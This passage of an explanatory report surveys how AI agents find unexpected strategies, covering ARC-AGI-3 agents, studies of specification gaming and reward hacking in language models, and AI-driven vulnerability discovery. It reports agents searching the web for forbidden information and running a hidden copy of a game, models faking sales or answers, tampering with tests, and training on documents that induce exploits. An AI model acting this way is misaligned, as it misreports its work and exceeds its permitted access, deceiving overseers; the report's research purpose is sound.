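An agent can also get far in Minecraft without training on text about the game. Dreamer learns a neural network that predicts the effects of its actions, then improves its policy on experience simulated by that network. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game from scratch.

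The two agents' speeds are not directly comparable because they had different interfaces. Voyager's programs call ready-made functions for jobs such as mining a block or crafting an item, while Dreamer had to learn much of this by practice. In the warehouse, this would be like giving one robot "open the hatch" as a single action and another only the eight motor moves. Because of this difference, Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that see the screen and issue low-level controls.

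Their budgets aren't comparable either. One Voyager prompt can launch a program that takes many steps in the game, and the count of 160 prompts excludes the computing used to train GPT-4, whereas Dreamer's budget includes learning the game. As with the robot that had to learn to open the hatch, the comparison depends on whether earlier learning counts.

A later version, Dreamer 4, falls between the two. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes it as the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded experience, without access to the game. The recordings were 2,500 hours of people playing, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated). Dreamer 4 therefore drew on human knowledge of Minecraft through key presses and mouse movements instead of text.

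### Hidden rules and a score that counts moves

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players have to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games that rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and use no numbers, letters or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The foundation also checked that a million random steps would not complete any level after the first.

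The score compares the number of actions an agent uses on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. In official runs, the foundation stops an agent at five times the human count, when finishing would earn 4%. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero.

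This scoring heavily penalises exhaustive trial and error in the game, but it does not count reasoning or tool calls. Like Wolpert and Macready's count of evaluations, it excludes any search that an agent does inside its own simulator of the game.

### Systematic exploration against early agents

Before the full release, the foundation ran a contest on six preview games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry that used no language model and no training. The program divides each image into single-coloured regions and ranks them by how likely they are to be buttons or other interactive objects. It also records every state it has seen and the actions it has tried in each, then heads for the nearest state with an untried action.

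With 4,000 actions per game, the agents completed these numbers of levels:

| Agent | Three private games | Three public games |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | Not reported |
| Graph exploration | 10 | 9 |

The language-model agent did slightly worse than random play, though its result comes from a single official run, while the other results are medians of five runs. With up to 96,000 actions per game, graph exploration completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. It failed on levels with very large numbers of states.

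Basic knowledge about images helped the random agent a lot. Some games let the player click any of 4,096 cells, but most of these choices are redundant if a whole region acts as one button. When Rudakov and colleagues gave the agent only the division of the image into regions, it completed seven levels in two of the public games without using more actions.

The contest ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the released benchmark's formula, an agent that takes 4,000 actions on a level with a human baseline of 50 would score 0.016%.

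### The latest scores and the two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a language model to the game and carries information from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness treats every provider's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

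Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results, gives more recent scores:

| Language model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

An earlier experiment helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. In OpenAI's test of its own model, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.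 The model's weights did not change, so the gain came from retaining more of what it had learned during play.

Astra's results at different effort settings support the same conclusion. Reasoning effort is a rough measure of how much a language model searches internally before it acts. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. More reasoning seems to have mattered mainly when Astra could not keep its earlier conclusions, but the scores with the Provider Adapter were also so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

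### Rodionov's four agents

An agent can also write its environment model as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that wrote a Python simulator of each game, checked it against past observations, simplified it and used it to plan. The results were promising but did not show which of these parts mattered.

To find out, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent in June and July 2026. All four used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run Python. Their instructions differed as follows:

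1. The textual version had to keep a written description of how the game worked.
2. The executable version also had to maintain a simulator and a planner as working code.
3. The simplification version received additional prompts to replace special cases in the code with general rules.
4. The verification version also received templates and checking programs. These replayed every recorded attempt in the simulator and compared each predicted image with the real one, cell by cell.

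Rodionov ran each version with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. Every combination played the 25 public games once, starting each game with no memory of the others. The table shows average scores out of 100:

| Language model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
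| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Switching from GPT-5.4 to the stronger GPT-5.5 helped all four versions, adding about 24 points on average. Raising the effort setting also helped all four, adding about 14. Requiring an executable environment model lowered the score in three of the four settings, and the average across all four fell by 1.8 points.

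The four averages can also show whether the model and the effort level interact. Starting from GPT-5.4 at high effort, switching to GPT-5.5 alone added 24.1 points, extra effort alone added 13.7, and both together added 38.2. The two effects are almost exactly additive, unlike those in the invented table of unanticipated strategies. But GPT-5.5 may differ from GPT-5.4 in reasoning skill as well as knowledge, and the averages measure game scores rather than the number of unanticipated strategies.

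### What verification added and what it cost

The verification version ranked first in all four settings, beating the runner-up by 0.6 to 7 points. The cause could be the checks themselves or the templates and fixed code structure that came with them. Rodionov also did not test verification without simplification, and simplification seemed to hurt the weakest combination of language model and effort.

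Replaying past attempts can expose a simulator's errors about what the agent has seen. This offers some protection against planner overfitting, but a simulator can reproduce every past attempt and still be wrong about a state the agent has never visited.

Rodionov measured resource use in tokens, weighted by the relative prices of the different kinds. The verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the textual one. With GPT-5.5, the textual version at extra-high effort scored 72.51 and used 68 million weighted tokens, while the verification version at high effort scored 65.64 and used 205 million. Someone with a limited budget would have done better to spend it on reasoning effort than on verification.

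With only one run per game, the scores also depend heavily on chance. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on a game where the textual version scored 90.56. If it had matched that score, its overall average would have risen by 3.4 points, which is more than its lead over the textual version in that setting.

Rodionov calls this kind of failure tunnel vision. In a separate batch, which Rodionov excluded because a computer restart cut it short, an agent took 1,008 actions on a first level with a human baseline of 61. When a later version of the agent failed repeatedly, it received a prompt asking what evidence it might have overlooked. The agent's average rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but Rodionov had also made the game software faster, which may explain part of the increase.

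### The same test with a later language model

Rodionov then compared updated textual and verification versions using GPT-5.6 Sol. The 25 games have 183 levels, and their human baselines total 17,135 actions.

| Version and effort | Score | Unfinished levels | Total actions | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.34 | 5 | Not reported | 32 million |
| Verification, extra high | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
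| Textual, maximum | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Verification, maximum | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

At maximum effort, the textual version finished every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, so it did not need a permanent simulator, simplification prompts or replay checks to complete the public games efficiently. Verification still raised scores, and it let the agent finish every level at the lower effort setting.

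The same language model had scored 38.3% on these games in OpenAI's test at maximum effort, even with its reasoning retained. Rodionov's agent could also run code and keep files, and it received more detailed prompts, so the comparison is not controlled. The results still suggest that an agent can benefit greatly from tools without maintaining a full simulator.

### Explicit and implicit environment models

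The textual version still had an explicit environment model, its written description of the game, although this could not be run as a program. Its success therefore does not show that an agent can do without an environment model. The agent could also predict results in its reasoning, or write short scripts to test an idea and then discard them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that in a language-model agent, the policy and the environment model are the same network. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, a capable agent may likewise have an environment model that nobody asked it to write down.

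Rodionov's experiment therefore directly varied how the agent had to express its understanding, which may also have changed how much it understood. Writing a simulator can help by forcing the agent to make vague ideas precise, but it can also use up effort on visual details that don't matter for winning.

Some agents choose to write simulators. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game with guards in a test that let it run code. Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Agents built on strong language models may increasingly decide for themselves whether to write an explicit model of the environment or rely on an implicit one.

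### New routes or fewer wasted moves

The agent used 41% fewer actions than people did on their first attempts, which included moves made to find out how the game worked. The lower count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent found shorter solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes first attempts from an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest actions a player needs after learning the rules and the goal.

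Suppose the optimal playthrough of a level takes 40 actions and the human baseline is 100, because people spend 60 actions on experiments and mistakes. An agent that follows the same 40-step route but spends only 19 extra actions finishes in 59, which is 41% fewer than the human baseline, without finding anything new.

The available evidence fits this explanation better than the idea that the systems found new routes. ARC Prize observes that once leading systems understand a game's mechanics, they generally carry out solutions about as efficiently as people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the action count includes both exploration and the final route.

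A better test would compare the agents' routes with the optimal playthroughs. An agent whose route was shorter than the designers' estimated minimum would have found one they had missed. A route of ordinary length could also be new, so the designers would have to list the solutions they expected before seeing the results. Rodionov has published the full records of the runs, which would make the comparison possible.

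The benchmark score can't serve as a substitute. The foundation's paper describes a hypothetical agent that finds a two-action exploit in a level with a human baseline of 20. This agent gets the same credit as one that finishes in 17 actions, because the formula caps the ratio at 1.15. The designers chose the cap to stop such exploits from distorting the average, but it also hides the strategies most likely to surprise them.

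The efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need substantially more actions than people even when they solved a game. That expectation was about how well the systems would perform, so exceeding it doesn't imply that they used unexpected strategies.

### Public games and the world outside them

The games in Rodionov's study were public before the release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have been trained on material about them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a language model might still recognise a game from its images. A low action count could then reflect a remembered solution rather than an environment model learned quickly during play.

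Rodionov did not test the agents on private games, which are harder and use many different mechanics. Astra's 99.9% came from games the foundation doesn't publish, so it is better evidence that a language-model agent can learn unfamiliar rules. But Astra is a different language model and used a different harness, so its result can't confirm the ranking of Rodionov's four versions.

The clearest candidates for unanticipated strategies in this work appeared outside the games. While developing the first agent, Rodionov found that the test software exposed enough information for an agent to identify the game and search the web. In one clear case, an agent got information it wasn't supposed to have. Another agent apparently started a second copy of the game as a simulator, where its moves would not count towards its score. Rodionov blocked these methods before the four-version study.

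An agent that started a second copy of the game would have an exact model of its environment without having to infer the rules. Starting one requires knowing how software runs on a computer, which ordinary training text covers well. No amount of searching through the game's keys and clicks could have found this strategy.

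## What makes language models exploit flawed tasks

Whether a language model exploits a flawed task depends on whether it notices the flaw, chooses to use it, and can carry out the exploit. Only noticing the flaw bears directly on where unanticipated strategies come from. An agent that knows how to start a second copy of its game, for example, may still decide not to. Suppose a model notices a flaw in 40% of attempts, chooses to use it in 30% of those, and succeeds half the time when it tries. Its exploit rate is 6%. Doubling any one of these figures raises the rate to 12%, so we can't tell from the rate alone which of them changed.

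### Eight settings with a built-in flaw

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not want.

| Setting | What counted as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
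| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Meeting a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Programming (an easy and a hard version) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice with revealed scores | Picking a wrong answer after the prompt says it will probably score well |
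| Multiple choice with rewards | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

All the leading language models in the study used the exploits at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

The researchers then examined the effect of reinforcement learning with four pairs of language models. In each pair, the developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and programming. In every pair, the second model exploited flawed tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on reasoning written by two other models that had been through reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%.

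The exploit rate rose in all but one of the settings. The average relative increase was 301% in the three coding settings (the researchers count data entry as coding) and 43% in the others. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks may have rewarded similar exploits or taught general habits of reasoning that lead to them. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the training.

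The language models exploited flaws more often after reinforcement learning partly because they had become more competent. Before it, they had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and cheating at a task requires some ability to do it. After reinforcement learning, they also mentioned the flaws more often in their reasoning, perhaps because they noticed more of them, or perhaps only because they wrote down more of what they noticed.

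The size of the increase also depends heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. (Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming.) According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, a 23-fold rise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, a different descendant, and found a rise of only 56%. When the starting rate is very low, even a small absolute rise can be a large multiple, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates for different kinds of exploit.

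### More reasoning with the same weights

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's knowledge, competence and inclinations together, so comparing the four pairs does not isolate the effect of search. Changing the reasoning effort comes closer, because the weights stay the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high effort in six language models. Three of them had a reasoning budget of 2,480 tokens at low effort and 16,000 at high effort.

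All six language models exploited more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped in three cases. If effort made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise about 1.6% of the time. This suggests that more effort increases exploitation on average, although the six results are not fully independent because they come from the same settings. However, every model exploited less with more effort in at least one setting, and the two Claude models exploited at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

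Extra reasoning can help a system find an exploit, but it also gives the system time to reconsider using it. A small overall effect could therefore result from two larger effects that partly cancel out.

### Willingness more than discovery

The study's main limitation is that the researchers deliberately made the exploits easy to carry out so that they could compare strong and weak language models. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt identifies the wrong answer that will score well. Models have almost nothing to discover in such a task, so the exploit rate mostly measures how willing they are to use the exploit.

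One of the researchers' tests supports this reading. They added an instruction not to use the exploit specific to each setting. The instruction mentions the exploit, so the language models had at least as much information as before. Yet the exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming ones.

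In the data-entry setting, the researchers also told the language models to skip any task they could not solve. Exploit rates fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the rest. Many of the invented answers may therefore have come from uncertainty about what else to do.

The researchers built every flaw into the tasks and defined in advance what would count as exploiting it. A higher exploit rate in these settings therefore does not mean they saw more unanticipated strategies.

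### Teaching exploits through documents

Researchers can supply knowledge more directly by training a language model on documents that describe exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the method and reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available language models:

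1. Generate tens of thousands of invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that describe particular exploits, and train the language model on them.
2. Train it briefly to follow instructions or complete coding tasks.
3. Apply reinforcement learning on programming tasks that contain those flaws, without mentioning the exploits in the prompt.

In another version, the language model gets no documents, but the prompt hints at the exploits.

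MacDiarmid and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether learning to exploit tasks leads to wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, and they found that it did. The documents alone did not increase misbehaviour, and it did not develop when the exploits were prevented during reinforcement learning.

The more relevant evidence on the role of knowledge is second-hand. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits without documents or hints.

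Golechha and colleagues trained four language models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on about 70,000 documents describing three exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Despite this knowledge, they hardly ever used the exploits on programming tasks unless the prompt encouraged them.

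During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tasks in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to use them. A likely explanation is that the GPT-OSS models could recall the exploits in conversation but almost never tried them on a task, so reinforcement learning had almost no exploits to strengthen. Without hints in the prompt, the researchers also had to encourage exploration, partly by increasing the number of attempts at each problem. The models therefore needed search as well as knowledge from documents to learn the exploits.

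Golechha and colleagues disabled the exploits in their comparison runs, which tests whether exploiting causes misbehaviour but not whether Olmo would have found the exploits without the documents. An informal report from June 2026, *research note on negated reward hacking*, compared runs with and without such documents, using the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B and two runs per group. Without documents, the model didn't learn to exploit the tasks in either run. With documents, exploit rates were higher but varied widely between runs. In another group, each document carried warnings that its content was false, but the model still learned about the exploits and used them about as much as it did with documents that had no warnings.

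However, the language models in this experiment mostly ignored the exploits in the documents and used a simpler one, so the documents must have helped in some way other than supplying the strategy. They may have made cheating seem more normal. They may also simply have made training smoother, because in the runs without documents, the models spent most of their time learning to keep their answers short.

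### Facts and encouragement

Documents about exploits can convey an attitude as well as facts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. During 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the tasks after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, faster and more reliably than without the documents.

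Jose and Stastny expected this because the documents supplied both knowledge of the exploits and a favourable view of them. The experiment does not separate their effects. However, the prompt included hints about the exploits whether or not the language model had read the documents, so the documents had less knowledge to add. This raises the likelihood that the favourable view was a cause.

An earlier experiment varied the attitude more cleanly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents, one claiming that Claude never exploits flawed tasks and the other that it often does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it and used related keywords about equally often.

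The largest language model in the series exploited 4.7% of tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the documents that described Claude as an exploiter, and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. Since the two sets covered similar topics, the difference probably came from how they described Claude's character. So a language model can become more likely to exploit a task without learning a new exploit.

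These results are preliminary, and the effects weakened considerably after further, more realistic training. Even after training on the documents that encouraged exploiting, models tried to tamper with tests only 0.09% of the time, and the more realistic training reduced this to about zero.

Even a small share of demonstrations can teach language models to exploit a task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the program that tested their answers. The paper reports that contaminating just 1% of the training examples with exploits was enough for models to learn the behaviour, which reinforcement learning then amplified. A demonstration shows both how an exploit works and that it is an acceptable way to respond, so this method also fails to separate a model's knowledge of exploits from its inclination to use them.

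### Exploits that nobody had described

Yudelson and Ivanov applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of flawed programming tasks, without using any documents about exploits. They used a curriculum to encourage exploration. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily.

In one environment, the researchers varied how the tests worked and thought this made it impossible for any single exploit to succeed on every task, but both language models found one that did. In a separate environment kept out of training, a trained language model mainly used a different exploit from the one the researchers expected.

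GPT-OSS 120b is one of the language models that did not learn to exploit tasks after reading Golechha and colleagues' documents, but it did so without them in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and training methods, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. GPT-OSS also already had extensive knowledge of how software runs, which Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment did not vary.

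The trained language models often searched only briefly. In unfamiliar environments, they tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop, even if they had misunderstood how the task was scored. In one maze task, a language model could have found the scoring file by looking around the computer. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the file successfully, so the obstacle in that task was finding the flaw. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged exploration.

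### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base language model?

The original GPT-OSS might also have produced the universal exploit if somebody had sampled enough of its answers. Researchers similarly disagree about whether reinforcement learning finds correct solutions in mathematics and programming that the base language model (the version before this training) could not produce, or only makes existing ones more likely.

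They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a language model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base language model solves the easier one in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. The average scores are:

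| Attempts ($k$) | Base | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 32 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Training makes this language model much better on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems when it has many attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base versions when given few attempts at each problem, but the base versions caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several families of language models and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base version with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from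 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A language model can reach the right number by luck despite faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the base version's reasoning by hand. Among the hardest problems it solved in one set, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The base version also gave a high probability to the trained versions' answers to two sample problems.

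Reinforcement learning directs the search towards solutions that the base language model could already express, much like telling the warehouse robot which three actions matter, and it may make other solutions less likely. By contrast, distillation, which trains the model on a stronger language model's written solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new patterns of reasoning from outside.

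Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning might stall on the hardest problems. A common method has the language model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt $i$ an advantage of

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing from the rewards. When the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts fail in more than 99% of groups.

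To get past this obstacle, Cai and colleagues worked in three rounds. In each round, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems the language model rarely or never solved. They gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 of these and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five language models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base versions, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

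This is evidence that the limit can move when training includes reinforcement learning. But the teacher's solutions supply outside knowledge, so the result fits the earlier finding about distillation and does not show that search alone is enough.

Results from longer training challenge Yue and colleagues more directly, because they left open whether a model given more reinforcement learning would eventually surpass its base version. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They also cite studies that reach conclusions more favourable to reinforcement learning by scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer. The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they studied different amounts of training and used different measures.

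No finite test can prove that the base language model could never have found a solution. If the model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts misses it about 97% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually include the answer, given enough attempts. As with the warehouse robot's eight motor moves, it is more practical to ask how improbable a strategy was before training.

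### Separating knowing, finding and choosing

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment that partly separates finding an exploit from choosing to use it. The experiment used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers trained language models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

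GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally good at finding exploits when asked, so inclination probably explains most of the difference in how often they used them. Assuming each model used only exploits it could also find when asked, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it could find and Qwen used less than 15%. But a language model may never look for exploits unless asked, so the gap could reflect whether the models searched as well as whether they used what they found.

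*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests a different kind of knowledge, the ability to predict what the evaluator will accept. In its environment, visible exploits appeared only in language models that showed this ability when questioned directly. Safety training seemed to partly suppress the exploits without removing the ability. The ability and the exploits both appeared only in models above a certain size. Understanding the evaluator may be necessary for exploiting it, or both may come from some other effect of size.

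A fuller experiment would start with identical copies of one language model and give them four sets of documents. The sets would either include or leave out facts about exploits, and would either approve of exploiting or stay neutral. Each copy would then get either a short or a long period of reinforcement learning. Before and after that training, the experimenters would take three measurements:

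1. **Knowing:** describe an exploit and ask what score the evaluator would give it.
2. **Finding:** ask the language model to look for flaws without describing any, and measure pass@k for exploits at several values of $k$.
3. **Choosing:** describe the flaw, assign the task normally, and count how often the language model uses the exploit.

The designers would also need to list every exploit they expect, so that they can count surprises as well as exploits. If longer training raised the finding score at one attempt but not at 1,000, it would mostly have made the language model more likely to use strategies it could already find. If neutral facts raised the score at 1,000 attempts too, and some of the extra exploits appeared in neither the documents nor the designers' list, the added knowledge would have led the model to strategies that the same amount of search had missed without it.

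## Software testing and agent incidents outside the laboratory

Programmers were searching real software for overlooked behaviour long before language models could read code. Their main automated method is fuzzing, which CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) defines as feeding a program random or deliberately malformed data to detect bugs. A typical modern fuzzer works much like an evolutionary algorithm:

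1. Take an input from a collection, such as a small video file, and change some of it at random.
2. Run the program on the result.
3. Report the input if the program crashes or an attached checker detects a memory error.
4. Keep the input for further mutation if it made the program run code that no earlier input had reached.

Nothing in the fuzzing loop represents what the code is for. People supply some understanding beforehand by choosing starting files and writing a harness, the small program that passes inputs to the code under test. CERT Polska considers fuzzing's one drawback to be the hours of preparation before each run.

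Suppose a program runs its faulty code only when the input contains one particular eight-byte value. A fuzzer that tries 10,000 random values per second needs about 58 million years on average to find it. If the program checks one byte at a time and the fuzzer keeps each byte that matches, it needs at most 2,048 tries. A language model that reads the source code may be able to copy the value from it.

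An unnoticed software fault allows behavior that the developers overlooked. An input that triggers the fault scores well with the fuzzer's evaluator, and the developers did not foresee that input. The number of new faults found is therefore a closer measure of the number of unanticipated strategies than most scores in laboratory studies.

### An FFmpeg fault that fuzzers missed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a new language model on real software in April 2026. Each agent received a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a fault might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it reported a fault or gave up.

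One of its finds was a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a library that many browsers and streaming services use to process video. The library kept a table of which section of a frame each block of pixels belonged to, with one number reserved to mean "no section". In a very abnormal video, a real section could get the reserved number, causing the program to write to memory it should not touch.

According to Anthropic, automated testing tools called fuzzers had run a faulty line of code in a video-processing program five million times without catching the problem, because they never ran it in the state that made it fail. A fuzzer that selects for inputs reaching new code has no reason to keep one that reaches an old line in a slightly different state. An agent reading the code can notice that two parts of the program treat the same number differently, without first finding a video that triggers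 the failure. The five million figure may overstate how thoroughly the fuzzers had tested the line, because one video can run it many times.

Most experiments on specification gaming use flaws that researchers planted or made easy to find, but nobody had done either with this fault. It was also a real fault, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the FFmpeg project thanked Anthropic for working patches.

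Understanding can also help a search recognise success. If a login system lets in a stranger, the program does not crash, so a fuzzer that triggers this fault does not detect it, however long it runs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such faults because it could tell what a login function was supposed to do. However, they could not check these finds as reliably as memory errors, which an automatic checker confirms.

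### The searching behind the finds

The FFmpeg work took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also uncovered several other important faults. In the operating system OpenBSD, a thousand runs costing under $20,000 uncovered a 27-year-old fault and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old fault cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

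The language model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting faults. The agents then worked through the files in that order, each concentrating on a different one. More runs covered more of the code, but the model's knowledge determined where the agents looked first.

In another Anthropic test, each language model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe of five categories, while the newer Mythos Preview produced 595. Since the models had the same number of runs, Mythos Preview's advantage came from what happened within each run. It may have known more or reasoned for longer.

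The comparison with fuzzers is less fair, because the fuzzers had already searched this software for years. Suppose a library starts with 1,000 faults and fuzzing removes 900 of them. If an agent then finds 60 of the remaining 100 and another month of fuzzing finds none, the comparison counts 60 faults for the agent and none for fuzzing, although fuzzing has found 15 times as many overall.

Outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims at the time because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic withheld details of the rest. The published cases, like the anecdotes from evolutionary computation, are the most interesting ones. Calculating a success rate would require counting the runs that found nothing.

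### Finding the same fault again

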